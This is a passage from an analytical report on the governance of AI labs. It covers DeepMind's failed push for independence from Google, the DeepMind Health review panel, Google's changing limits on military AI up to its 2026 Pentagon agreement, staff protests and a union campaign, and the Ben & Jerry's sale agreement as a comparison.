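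Hassabis and his colleagues then prepared to leave. They planned to raise $5 billion and start again outside Google, and Hoffman was willing to put in $1 billion. The threat of leaving was the founders' main source of power. If the leading researchers had left together, Google would have kept the lab's records but few people who could continue its work.

The threat would have been expensive to carry out, however. DeepMind reported a loss of £477 million for 2019, roughly $600 million at the time, and Alphabet also waived about £1.1 billion of the lab's debt. At that rate of loss, $5 billion would have lasted about eight years. It would have run out sooner because nearly all of DeepMind's revenue came from other Alphabet companies and would have stopped. The researchers would also have lost access to Google's computers. Hoffman's money covered a fifth of the $5 billion, and the founders would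 have had to raise the rest from investors who might have wanted control themselves.

In 2018 the talks turned to a plan for a separate company with $15 billion of funding. The amount mattered for independence as well as research, because a lab with many years of funding in hand could refuse Alphabet's requests and still pay its staff.

Hodson's article appeared in March 2019, during these efforts. Its unnamed sources said the founders had solid legal control over their most important future invention. If so, they would have had little reason to spend three years on a new structure or to plan an exit costing $5 billion. The agreement may well have existed as Hodson described it, but Hassabis evidently did not think it was enough.

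The founders' position weakened. Pichai, who had opposed the 2016 terms, became chief executive of Alphabet in December 2019, and Suleyman left DeepMind for a job at Google that month. In May 2021, Parmy Olson reported the end of the talks in the Wall Street Journal, in *Google Unit DeepMind Tried—and Failed—to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*. The founders had asked, among other things, for a legal structure of the kind non-profit groups use. In Britain such groups are often companies limited by guarantee, which have members and no shareholders, so Alphabet would have had no shares with which to take back control. Google refused, and oversight of DeepMind's work went to an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives.

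Seven years after the sale, the founders therefore had less formal protection than they had originally asked for. As the economic theory of ownership would predict, their bargaining position had been strongest before they signed, when they had a choice of buyers. Their later threats to leave kept Google negotiating for years but never got it to sign an agreement.

### The panel that watched DeepMind Health

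While those talks continued in secret, DeepMind publicly tried a smaller form of oversight. It had begun working with the Royal Free, a London hospital trust in the National Health Service (NHS), in July 2015. Their main product was Streams, a phone app that warned doctors when a patient's kidneys were failing. In February 2016, DeepMind set up a medical unit, DeepMind Health, and announced a panel of outsiders to review it. According to the Science Media Centre's *Launch of report from DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel*, the company asked the members to serve that June.

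The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) had nine members, including Richard Horton, the editor of the medical journal *The Lancet*, and Eileen Burbidge, a venture capitalist. Julian Huppert, a former member of Parliament, chaired it. Suleyman wanted people who "could be angry and critical", he recalled in *Independent Reviewers release first annual report on DeepMind Health* (Suleyman and King, 2017). The panel was to judge how far DeepMind Health lived up to the highest possible standards. DeepMind Health's *Independent Reviewers* (2017) describes the members as free to "ask any questions, explore any areas" and reach their own conclusions.

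The panel's terms were very good by the usual standards of board design. It met four times a year to review data-sharing agreements, privacy, security and products, and it published an annual report. Hetan Shah, then head of the Royal Statistical Society, told the Science Media Centre that the panel had unrestricted access and its own budget, and that its members had signed no non-disclosure agreements. Few advisory boards have even one of these. However, the panel could not stop a project, and it depended on the company it was reviewing for its existence.

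Much of the panel's early work concerned a mistake that DeepMind and the hospital had made before the panel existed. To test Streams, the Royal Free had given DeepMind the records of 1.6 million patients. Hodson, then at New Scientist, revealed the scale of the transfer in 2016, and in July 2017 Britain's data protection regulator found it unlawful, chiefly because the hospital had not properly told the patients. Press reports differ over who was at fault. Quartz's *Even the experts probing DeepMind aren't clear how it uses health data* says the firm handled the data unlawfully, while BloombergQuint's *Alphabet's DeepMind Should Clarify Profit Model, Panel Says* (2018) says the hospital transferred it illegally. BloombergQuint is closer to the legal position, because the regulator ruled against the Royal Free, which was responsible for the records under data protection law. DeepMind admitted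 it had underestimated how complicated the rules on patient data were.

The panel published its first report two days later. It found no sign, "as far as we can ascertain", that DeepMind Health shared data with Google (Digital Health News, *DeepMind Health told to change its public perception*, 2017). But it warned that the public would suspect otherwise and that the suspicion could hold up useful work. The panel had reason to qualify its finding, because members who meet four times a year can ask to see everything and still not know what to ask for. Quartz's impression from the press briefing was that even the reviewers were unsure how DeepMind applied AI to health data.

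A year later the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018), by then with eight members, reviewed what had changed since its earlier complaints. It also took on harder subjects, which the Science Media Centre lists as including the unit's business model, its relationship with Alphabet, the evidence that its products helped patients, and twelve principles of ethical conduct for companies that work in health. Digital Health News' *Deepmind Health should be ‘more transparent about business model’* (2018) reported that the panel wanted DeepMind to explain how it would make money. Lovett's *Independent review of DeepMind raises questions over company's business model, monopoly threat* adds that the members worried that the unit could become a monopoly. In its reply, King's *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*, the company praised the panel's "robust challenges".

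Five months after that report, in November 2018, Google announced that it would absorb the Streams team into a new division, Google Health. The panel closed, and DeepMind said that a body designed for a British unit would not suit a global one. That was a reasonable argument for redesigning the panel, but Google did not replace it with a comparable public one. DeepMind had assured the public that it would never link patients' data to Google's accounts or products. Julia Powles, a legal scholar who had studied the hospital deal with Hodson, called the transfer "trust demolition".

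The panel probably did some good. It got answers about security and data agreements that outsiders could not have got, and DeepMind knew that the same people would be back the next year. It had the most influence over matters that DeepMind could settle itself, and less over the relationship with Alphabet, where it was asking DeepMind to answer for its owner. Google closed the panel while reorganising a business, apparently not to silence it, and no rule required Google to keep it.

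### Trust or governance

Hassabis told Mallaby that he had at first wanted to guarantee safety in a "trustless" way, meaning one that would work even if the people involved could not rely on one another. These years led him to conclude that boards in general failed "when it came to the crunch", so he put his effort into earning the trust of Google's leaders. He could then help decide safety questions when they came up.

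There is a reasonable case for relying on a trusted executive rather than a formal board. Google's own outside advisory council on AI lasted about a week in 2019. OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so in 2023, but had to take him back within days. An executive whom the others trust also hears about plans before the company signs contracts, which the health panel could not do because it met only quarterly. Trust also brought Hassabis authority. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group, Google Brain, and put him in charge of both, which gave him control of far more of the company's AI than he would have had under his plan for nine directors.

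Hassabis's experience is weak evidence about strong boards, because he never had one. The board that met at SpaceX had nothing to decide, and its members had conflicts of interest. The health panel could only publish. The nine directors, who might have been able to say no, never took their seats. Google's long resistance is, if anything, a reason to think such a board would have made a difference, since a company has little reason to spend years fighting a board that would give way whenever it mattered. Independent directors would still have felt the pressure of a government threat, but unlike Hassabis's colleagues at the table, they would not have had Alphabet shares or careers to protect.

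Turner replies that if the seat were worth what Hassabis says, it should have produced something in April 2026, when Google signed its classified contract with the Pentagon over the objections of many of its own staff. Turner could find no binding concession to those objections in the reported terms. He accepts that Hassabis may have averted something worse. This is a serious gap in the argument, because Turner did not see the negotiations, and a private objection could have removed a bad clause without leaving a public record. But the dissenting staff had asked for binding limits on use, and such limits would presumably have appeared among the reported terms. Personal influence has had no visible success on military use, an issue DeepMind's founders had cared about enough to write into the sale agreement.

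Turner had also tried to use that influence. His *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) describes a 25-page plan for overseeing military contracts, which he wrote in his own time and sent to Hassabis on 1 April. Hassabis asked him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They left his message unanswered, then passed him to their subordinates, who liked the plan but said he would not hear back for months. Google signed before the end of April. This is Turner's account alone of private exchanges, and the delay may have had reasons he did not know about. Still, the episode shows a practical limit of relying on one sympathetic executive. Hassabis was responsible for thousands of people and had to delegate, and the people he delegated to had made no promise to anyone.

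The plan called for a modest review body of seven senior staff, two of them from Google's cloud business, which sells to the military. The body could delay a deal for at most ten days, and its advice would not bind management. But a yearly report to all AI employees would disclose every override, and management could not dissolve the body without giving notice and revealing its outstanding findings. Turner was trying to raise the chance that an override becomes known, at least inside the company (*p* in the earlier inequality). His design would also have kept the body from ending quietly, as the health panel did.

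But Turner's plan also depended on personal trust. It would have made Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, the "single root of trust", with the power to appoint the review body's members. Dean had signed a pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons, and Turner hoped that he would threaten to resign over the Pentagon contract. As far as Turner can tell, Dean did not. In August 2026 Dean left to start a company, and he has not publicly linked his departure to the contract. If Google had adopted the plan that spring, the review body would have lost its leader within five months, and Pichai would have been well placed to influence the choice of a successor.

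Turner concludes that society needs binding contracts, independent auditors and review bodies that nobody can quietly dissolve, and eventually legislation. DeepMind's history only partly supports him. By Hassabis's own account, the 2014 weapons promise was a term of a contract, and it did not hold. Nobody outside Google seems to have had both the right and the will to enforce it.

*Trust is not Governance* (Kirsch, 2026) makes a related objection and looks to a staff union as a remedy. DeepMind's British employees began a campaign for one in May 2026, after the Pentagon deal. It would be the first union at a leading AI lab, according to *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026). Staff who rely on a trusted executive lose that protection when the executive leaves, whereas a union survives the departure of any one member. A union also belongs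 to its members, so Google could not close it in a reorganisation.

Turner and Kirsch differ over where the staff's power lies. Turner thought that AI teams depend on a few people who are very hard to replace, so Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit but would care if ten of those few did, or perhaps Dean alone. On that view, a union organises the wrong people. But the few whom Turner approached had a great deal to lose by acting alone, and a union spreads that risk. British law limits what a union could win. An employer forced to recognise one must bargain with it over pay, hours and holidays, but not over the choice of customers. Strikers have legal protection only in a dispute about matters such as their own terms of work. The staff would probably have to turn their objection into a demand about their jobs, such as a right to refuse military projects.

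Hassabis's approach faced another kind of test on 5 August 2026, when he gave up the post of chief executive to become chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) explains that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over daily operations and the development of Google's Gemini models, reports to Pichai and does not have the title of chief executive. *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (Axios, 2026) mentions delayed models, departing researchers and the resignations over the Pentagon deal as background. Hassabis's new job brings him closer to the top of Alphabet, and he may be as persuasive as ever, but he no longer runs the lab. Kavukcuoglu does not inherit the trust that Hassabis earned over twelve years, whereas an independent director's rights would have passed to the next person to hold the seat.

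Hassabis's influence within Google gives him no say over what OpenAI or a Chinese lab decides to do, and he does not propose to rely on trust for the industry as a whole. "We're only one actor in this now", he said in remarks that Fortune (2026) published in April, counting five or six other leaders as well as the Chinese labs. By July, according to *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, he was asking for a standards body for the most advanced AI developers, inside the US government and modelled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers.

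## Google's limits on military use of AI, 2018 to 2026

Google's 2014 promise to DeepMind's founders covered only their own lab. The rest of Google had no published limits on military AI until 2018, when thousands of employees objected to a Pentagon contract and the company listed the uses it would refuse. Google dropped the bans on weapons and surveillance from that list in February 2025. In April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful purpose.

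### Project Maven and the list of 2018

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone surveillance footage as part of choosing targets. Google supplied some of the AI. In 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a petition against the work, and several resigned. Nolan (2026) recounts in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that managers defended the contract at first and then decided not to renew it.

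Google's change of course is unusually clear evidence that a company acted against its managers' wishes, because Google already had the contract and had argued for keeping it. But according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*, the data-analysis company Palantir took over the military's project, which has since grown into a $13 billion programme.

Google published its AI Principles in June 2018, days after it told staff that the Maven contract would lapse. Under the heading "Applications we will not pursue", it ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms. It also said it would keep working with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training.

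Later that year Google dropped its bid for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it could not be sure that the work would fit its principles, and that it lacked government certifications that parts of the contract required. The second reason makes the withdrawal weaker evidence that the principles constrained Google, because the company would probably have lost the bid anyway. The Pentagon later replaced the contract with one that several suppliers could share, and Google became one of them in December 2022.

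By then, Google had also begun to supply Israel under a contract called Project Nimbus, which, according to Biddle, gave the country's military and leading arms makers advanced AI tools. The 2018 principles were still in force, but Google had not promised in them to stay out of military work, and employees who read them that way were mistaken.

### The weapons pledge and the merger

DeepMind made a separate commitment in 2018, when the lab and its three founders signed a public pledge about lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. The signers promised to "neither participate in nor support" developing, making, trading or using them. More than 5,200 people have signed the pledge.

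The pledge and Google's principles prohibited different things. A program that suggested targets would fall outside the pledge if an officer approved every strike, but it could still have breached the principles. The principles applied only to what Google itself designed or deployed, whereas the pledge also ruled out "support". A company that sells a general-purpose model to an army building autonomous weapons might therefore break the pledge without breaking the principles. No board or court was responsible for deciding such cases, so each signer had to interpret the pledge alone.

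Google's merger of DeepMind with Google Brain in 2023 also made the older promise harder to interpret. In Hassabis's words, the 2014 agreement covered technology "coming out of DeepMind". Before the merger, it was clear which technology that was. Afterwards, a combined group built the Gemini models, and Google's cloud business sold them. The promise could now be read as covering Google's most important AI product, or as covering only what the old lab had made, which mattered less every year. Google has never said publicly which reading it adopted. Sellers who want a use restriction to last should therefore specify what happens if the buyer merges the lab with another group.

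### The rewriting of February 2025

On 4 February 2025 Hassabis co-wrote a post announcing new principles. The main differences are as follows.

| Subject | Principles of 2018 | Principles of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | No AI for weapons whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly help to do so | No specific ban |
| Surveillance | No AI for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" | No specific ban |
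| Other risks of harm | Go ahead only if the benefits substantially outweigh the risks | The same test, now for all uses |
| International law and human rights | No technology whose purpose contravenes them | Work should be in line with them |

Hassabis told an interviewer afterwards that "nothing's changed about our principles", because Google had always required the benefits to outweigh the harms substantially. The 2018 principles did include that test, but they also included two bans that applied regardless of the benefits. A weapons project now has to pass only the test. Turner pointed out the discrepancy in an internal channel, where many colleagues said they were disappointed.

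Turner's deeper objection in *Why I left Google DeepMind* is that people commit to principles in advance so that they cannot talk themselves out of them later. A company that weighs each case separately can always find that the benefits are large enough. Hassabis, by contrast, told his biographer that anyone who draws bright lines years ahead will probably draw them in the wrong places.

The 2018 list gives him some support. Google wrote it with products built for a specific purpose in mind, such as Maven's image analysis. Causing injury is not the "principal purpose" of a general-purpose model like Gemini, so a lawyer for Google could have argued that the weapons ban did not cover it. An opponent would have replied that the ban also mentioned "implementation", and that a model picking targets was implemented to cause injury. The ban did need rewriting, but its fault was that it might allow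 too much, which is a reason to tighten it rather than remove it.

Hassabis defended the change mainly on geopolitical grounds, saying that the world had become more dangerous and that he no longer took it for granted that democratic values would win. He also thought that government work helped Google in other regulated fields, such as banking and health care. Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer who left Google in 2023, guessed that the company feared ill treatment by the Trump administration if it refused to make weapons, though he stressed that he had no inside information. Google made the change fifteen days after Trump's inauguration. The timing fits Hinton's guess a little better, since the dangers Hassabis described had been building for years, but both men could be right.

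### The classified agreement of April 2026

On 9 January 2026 the Pentagon gave its AI contractors 180 days to accept "any lawful use" terms. After Anthropic refused, the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk". Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reports that Google signed its agreement on 27 April, 72 days before the deadline. The agreement amended a $200 million contract under which the military already used Gemini on unclassified systems, according to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* (2026).

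Neither Google nor the Pentagon has published the text of their agreement. The technology news site The Information first reported its terms, and a Pentagon official later confirmed the "lawful use" language to the Washington Examiner (*Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, 2026). That central term is therefore fairly certain, but the exact wording of the rest depends more heavily on The Information's source.

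Under its agreement with Google, the Pentagon may use the company's AI for "any lawful government purpose". The agreement names two uses, mass surveillance inside the United States and autonomous weapons that lack "appropriate human oversight and control", and states that the AI "is not intended for, and should not be used for" either. Google has no "right to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", and it must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

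Critics call the sentence about surveillance and weapons non-binding because it expresses an expectation and creates no duty. Lawyers who want to forbid something usually write "shall not". Even a firmer verb would not settle who decides what oversight is "appropriate", and Google has no veto that would let it act on its own view. The word "lawful" does not rule out mass surveillance either. Legal experts told Nolan that US agencies may legally buy personal data from commercial brokers and use AI to combine it into detailed profiles, which amounts in practice to mass surveillance.

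The duty to adjust filters matters because Google cannot monitor what happens on a classified network. The only Google limits that would remain in place there are the model's trained refusals and the software that blocks certain requests. There are good reasons to loosen some of these, since a filter that stops the public from asking about explosives would hinder a bomb disposal team. But the reported terms do not specify any point at which Google may refuse to loosen them further. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Nolan that Google would have to remove any safeguard that kept the government from doing something lawful.

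Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that OpenAI claims to have kept "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms. Bullock thought OpenAI's contract also seemed to include some guarantee about mass domestic surveillance, which Google's does not. He added that OpenAI had published only a small part of the contract and that other clauses might undo the guarantee. The legal site Lawfare was similarly cautious about judging OpenAI's agreement without the full document. The ranking of the two contracts is therefore provisional, but the reported weaknesses in Google's do not depend on the comparison.

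Google describes its service as API access, meaning that the customer's software sends requests to a standard commercial model. Turner guesses that the model runs on servers inside the military's own network, with no connection back to Google, but Google's statement also mentions access "on Google infrastructure." A DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan anonymously thought that current models were too large and slow to run on a drone. The researcher worried more about the precedent, because the same terms could later apply to models better suited to weapons.

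### Petitions, resignations and a union

Google's staff began to organise before the company signed the contract. In late February, about 250 people in DeepMind and Google's research division signed a letter asking Jeff Dean, the chief scientist, to stop any deal that crossed their red lines. In March, over 900 Google employees joined a public pledge of solidarity with Anthropic, according to EMARKETER's *Google’s AI defense deal opens federal dollars, ignites ethical debate*. More than 600 then signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse all classified work, arguing that Google could neither see nor stop harmful uses. He received it on the day Google signed the contract. By early May the letter had around 1,000 signatures, a quarter as many as the Maven petition, although Google's workforce had nearly doubled since that petition.

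The protests had some effect on the Pentagon. Dean and a number of DeepMind researchers signed a brief supporting Anthropic in court, and the New York Times reported that this worried some Pentagon officials, who remembered Maven and feared that Google would back out again. Turner, who recruited Dean and nearly half of the other DeepMind signers, thinks the brief made the Pentagon hesitate, but any delay lasted only weeks. The same fear may have encouraged officials to insist on a contract that gave Google no veto, though nobody has reported that they did.

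Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven in 2018, said that layoffs had since made workers more cautious and that Google had shut down internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Management never announced the contract to employees, and many did not know about it. Google's rivals had also signed, so it could argue that refusing would change nothing except its own legal and commercial risks. Google again faced angry staff in 2026, but this time it also faced a threat from the government.

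Few people resigned publicly. Turner left on 9 June and then knew of only one other person leaving over the contract, René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Android. Sofia Liguori followed in October, citing the contracts with both the US and Israel. She published DeepMind's employment agreement for researchers, which barred them for life from criticising the company, and in response the company is now looking to amend those clauses retroactively, as Steinhorn (2026) reports in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*. The amendment would not limit any military use, but it would make it easier for future objectors to speak.

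The staff's most durable effort is their campaign for union recognition. DeepMind's British employees began organising in February 2025, when Google dropped its ban on weapons work, and in May 2026 they asked the company to recognise the Communication Workers Union and Unite as their representatives. The Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) reports that 98 percent of the union's members at DeepMind voted to unionise. The Next Web's *In 2018, 4,000 Google employees killed a Pentagon contract* wrongly applied that figure to all of DeepMind's UK workers. Google told Fortune (2026) that no vote to unionise had taken place.

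The union wanted Google to stop supplying AI to the US and Israeli militaries, restore the weapons ban, let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds and set up an independent ethics body. In a sense, the staff were asking for what DeepMind's founders had obtained in 2014. Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026) reports that Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily for bargaining "on pay, hours and holiday" but offered talks through a public mediation service.

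The talks failed, and on 12 November the two unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that can order a ballot. A union official complained that management had treated the matter as an "administrative box-ticking exercise", while Google maintained that it had acted in good faith (Bot Mutiny, *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot*, 2026). Google had recently agreed to let another union, Prospect, recruit in its British offices. A new law had given unions a right to enter workplaces, so this was no sign that Google had accepted collective bargaining (Stan, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*, 2026).

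At the start of December 2026, Google DeepMind still had no recognised union. Organisers expected a ballot soon among some 1,000 to 1,200 employees, and they will win if more people vote for the union than against it. The company argues that even a recognised union could not bargain over which projects employees work on. If the union won a right to refuse projects anyway, Google could still take on those projects but might struggle to staff them. Employees told Steinhorn that DeepMind worries about losing researchers and has had no layoffs for years, so the weakness that Laura Nolan described in the wider industry may not yet apply to them.

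### How Turner's review body would have handled the contract

Turner signed the letter asking Pichai to refuse all classified work, but he thought that was the wrong place to set the limit. The 25-page plan he sent to Hassabis in April proposed two standards. Google's AI could not be part of a system that selects and attacks targets unless people had appropriate control over each attack, and no one could use it to turn bulk data into profiles of individuals who were not already under investigation. The plan would still have allowed a good deal of military work, including missile defence, logistics, research, and intelligence work on identified suspects.

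If the plan had been in force when the Pentagon asked for "any lawful government purpose", Google would have refused to treat lawfulness as its only standard and would have asked for the legal memoranda behind each intended use. The review body would then have compared those uses with the two standards. The plan gave the cloud business two of the body's seven seats, so it could make the commercial case but could not carry a vote by itself. Members would have had to recuse themselves only from their own deals. A neutral auditor acceptable to both Google and the government would have checked compliance afterwards. Turner proposed this because Google's own staff could not inspect classified work.

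The body could have delayed the contract by ten days at most, a small part of the Pentagon's 180 days, and Google had 72 days left when it signed. If the body had advised against the contract, Pichai could still have signed it, and the override would have appeared in a yearly report to all AI employees. The yearly schedule is the weaker part of the design, because employees might not have learned of an override in April until the following year, when the military would already have been relying on the models. A report within a month would have let employees keep pressing Google while it could still renegotiate.

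Turner made other concessions to managers. Legal privilege would have protected the review body's deliberations. This would have let members speak freely, but it might also have kept from a court the kind of record that damaged Krafton in its dispute with the *Subnautica* studio. Turner included some provisions mainly so he could trade them away, such as a right for a large majority of members to appeal to Alphabet's board. The chief scientist and the review body could together have retired the standards if Congress passed substantial laws on these uses.

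Turner accepts that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms. The plan would therefore have constrained Google only if Pichai had been prepared to lose the contract and perhaps be treated as Anthropic was. A version with the reporting rules but without the two standards might have been easier to adopt, and staff would still have learned what their managers had done.

Google never adopted any version of Turner's plan. Over lunch with Dean in March, Turner proposed that Dean lead the review body, but Dean did not take up the idea. Hassabis referred the plan to senior policy staff, who never sent Turner a verdict. Turner has since published a generic version for any company that sells both AI and cloud services. This account of the exchanges is Turner's own, and he warns readers that they cannot verify it. He also says that an expert in military law, whom he does not name, told him the plan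 was "actually pretty good".

### The drone contest that Google left

On 11 February 2026, two and a half months before it signed the classified agreement, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon prize contest for technology that would let a commander direct a swarm of autonomous drones by voice. The organisers had already picked its proposal to advance. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) cites records showing that the decision followed an internal ethics review, although Google's official reason was a lack of "resourcing".

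Google's withdrawal from the Pentagon's drone swarm contest may be the best evidence that an internal review at the company can stop a project. Google had written a proposal and won a place, and UAS Vision's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*, a reprint of Bloomberg's full report, says that several employees on the project were disappointed, so somebody at Google clearly wanted the work. Staff protest is an unlikely explanation, because the contest entry was not public when Google withdrew, and the employees' open letter to Pichai came more than ten weeks later. SlashGear's *Google Suddenly Drops Its Bid To Build America's Drone Swarms* wrongly puts the letter before the withdrawal.

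Google withdrew after an ethics review, but the review may not have been the reason. The company may have wanted its engineers to work on other projects. Its spokesperson said that it had chosen to focus on work where its models were most effective, and did not address questions about an ethics review. The records, as reported, also do not show whether any senior executive wanted to continue. Still, a company that hopes for more Pentagon business has an obvious reason to cite resources instead of a moral objection, and much less reason to record an ethics review that did not affect its decision.

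One possible reason a review stopped the drone project but not the much larger classified agreement is that the reviewers knew what the drones were for. Later stages of the drone contest called for "target-related awareness" and covered a mission from "launch to termination", and the Pentagon had said openly that it wanted more lethality. The agreement named no use. Reviewers have little basis for weighing benefits against harms when the customer may do anything lawful and need not tell them what it has done.

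Google also risked much less by leaving the drone contest than by refusing the classified agreement. It was one of several contestants for a shared prize, and OpenAI, Palantir and xAI stayed in, so the Pentagon hardly needed Google, and the company could withdraw without starting a quarrel. By April, however, the Pentagon had shown what it might do to a company that refused its general terms. In the inequality from the section on economic theory, the gain G and the government's penalty S were both small for the drone contest and large for the classified agreement.

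The decision-makers' rank probably mattered too. An ethics reviewer can overrule a team that wants to enter a contest, but the classified agreement concerned Google's whole relationship with the US government, and the people who approved it could overrule any reviewer. Turner's account supports this explanation, since senior managers assured him in March that the leadership would not sign such a deal, but it did.

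These explanations overlap, and two cases are too few to distinguish between them. A small contract with vague terms, or a huge one for an openly lethal purpose, would be more informative. Anthropic entered the drone contest after judging that its proposal respected its limits on autonomous weapons, though the organisers did not select it. The contest's subject therefore did not by itself determine whether a company would take part. Google's reviewers were apparently stricter about this project than Anthropic, which later refused the Pentagon's general terms.

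Google says that giving the military access to a standard model stops short of building something specially for it. The two do differ, because engineers who tune a system to control drones know what they are contributing to. But the reported terms would not stop the Pentagon, or another of its contractors, from using Gemini to turn spoken orders into drone commands. The later contract may therefore allow the use that the review had prevented, with Google doing less of the work and knowing less about it.

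Google is also moving its 90-person AI responsibility team out of DeepMind and into its global affairs department, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*. Critics fear that the team will lose access and independence. It is not publicly known whether the same people reviewed the drone project.

### Who should decide what is lawful

The Pentagon holds that a private supplier should not have the final say over how the military uses what it buys. Officials also say they do not want to conduct mass domestic surveillance or field fully autonomous weapons. The argument for the Pentagon's position is stronger than many of Google's critics acknowledge. Voters can remove a government, and courts and legislatures can restrain it, but Pichai and Turner are unelected. Ammunition manufacturers do not approve each target. Commanders also need to know that a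 tool will work during an operation, even if the supplier's staff oppose the war.

Part of the disagreement is about the word "veto". A company that could switch off its model during an operation would hold a power that most people would want a government to have. A contract that excludes autonomous targeting from the start is different, because the government knows the limit before it signs and can buy elsewhere. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, a prominent opponent of autonomous weapons, defended this second kind of limit at a conference in February, arguing that a company should be able to decline to sell its product for a given purpose without facing "economic destruction".

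The Pentagon could answer that the difference is smaller in practice. If a contract forbids targeting without "appropriate" human control, somebody has to judge what is appropriate, and a supplier that does so during a war nearly has a veto. Turner's neutral auditor was one way around this problem. Precise drafting is another, though nobody can foresee every use.

The Pentagon has itself weakened the argument from necessity. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, has said that it will never again depend on a single AI provider, and eight companies have now agreed to its terms. A refusal might frustrate an elected government that had only one supplier, but it does little harm when there are eight, so the case for punishing it is weaker. Having more willing suppliers also means that one company's refusal protects fewer people.

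Turner's main reply is that the executive branch first decides what is "lawful," often in secret, and the courts may never consider the question. He points to US strikes on boats off Venezuela, which the Pentagon considered legal and which had killed 215 people by late June 2026. He argues that most of the early victims were probably fishermen. A supplier that accepts "any lawful use" therefore accepts the government's interpretation of the law. Turner demanded the legal memoranda so that Google could decide whether to take part, while the government would still decide what the law allowed.

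Google has emphasised less controversial work, including logistics, translation for diplomats, vehicle maintenance and the defence of critical infrastructure. It also says it shares a "consensus" against using AI for mass surveillance at home, or for autonomous weapons that people do not properly oversee. Turner replies that Google could have sold AI for the uses it lists and excluded those it opposes, and that if it could not get such terms from the Pentagon, it could still have lobbied Congress for them.

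Legislation would address the Pentagon's objection directly, because elected representatives would set the limits. When Google signed, Congress had made little progress. Axios reported that advocates hoped to put safeguards into the annual defence bill. One group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, wanted a "five-second rule" for AI weapons, reasoning that a human operator with less than five seconds can only rubber-stamp the machine's choice.

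## Sale agreements tested by courts and regulators: Ben & Jerry's and WhatsApp

Courts or regulators have publicly examined the assurances that the sellers of Ben & Jerry's and WhatsApp obtained or gave about what would happen after the sale, although neither company is a dual-use case. DeepMind's sale agreement is still secret, but anyone can read the contract under which Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's and see which of its promises somebody had the power to enforce.

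### What Unilever promised in 2000

Unilever, a consumer goods company, paid $326 million for Ben & Jerry's, according to *$326 million persuades Ben & Jerry's to sell out* (The Seattle Times, 2000). Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield had founded the company in 1978 and used it to campaign on issues such as military spending. The merger agreement is an exhibit to *Ben and Jerrys v. Conopco Declaration of Ben Cohen With Exhibits* (Cohen, 2022).

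The agreement created a board of eleven. Unilever chose one director and the chief executive, who also had a seat. The independent directors chose their own successors. Although Unilever owned all the shares, it could remove an independent director only if a majority of the independent directors asked it to in writing.

The board had "primary responsibility" for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand. If a majority reasonably thought a step would damage the brand, the board could stop the chief executive from launching a product, changing product standards, approving marketing or licensing the trademark. Unilever controlled finance, operations and everything else the agreement did not give to the board. It also hired and fired the chief executive, after consulting some directors, and made the final decision on the annual business plan.

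These terms were unusually strong, but few people could enforce them because the agreement gave no rights to anyone who was not a party, with a few exceptions.

| Promise | Who could sue, apart from the parties |
|---|---|
| No large job cuts for two years, five years of operations in Vermont, a living wage | Henry Morgan and Jeffrey Furman, acting jointly, with Unilever paying their legal fees |
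| A single payment of at least $5 million to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation | The foundation |
| Rules on appointing and removing directors | Directors in office just before the breach, and rejected nominees |
| Yearly charitable contributions | Nobody |
| The board's authority over the social mission and the brand | Nobody |

The lawyers gave an outsider the right to sue over the promises to the workforce, and the money to do so, so they clearly knew how to write such terms. The reason they did not do the same for the social mission is unknown. Unilever may have refused, or the sellers may have assumed that the board could sue in the company's name, since Ben & Jerry's was itself a party to the agreement.

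### From the West Bank to an empty board

For two decades the arrangement mostly worked, and disagreements stayed private. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) recounts that the chief executive proposed closing a Vermont factory in 2008. According to the board, Unilever dropped the plan after the directors objected. If that is accurate, the board constrained its owner on a significant financial decision.

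In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank and would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. The chief executive added, against the board's wishes, that the brand would stay in Israel under a different arrangement. More than 30 US states had laws against dealing with companies that boycott Israel, and at least six told their pension funds to sell securities of Unilever, the parent company. New York's fund alone held $111 million of Unilever's shares. The cost these states imposed on Unilever because its subsidiary had refused some business is the quantity S in the earlier inequality. In June 2022 Unilever gave the licensee, Avi Zinger, the rights to keep selling the ice cream indefinitely under its Hebrew and Arabic names.

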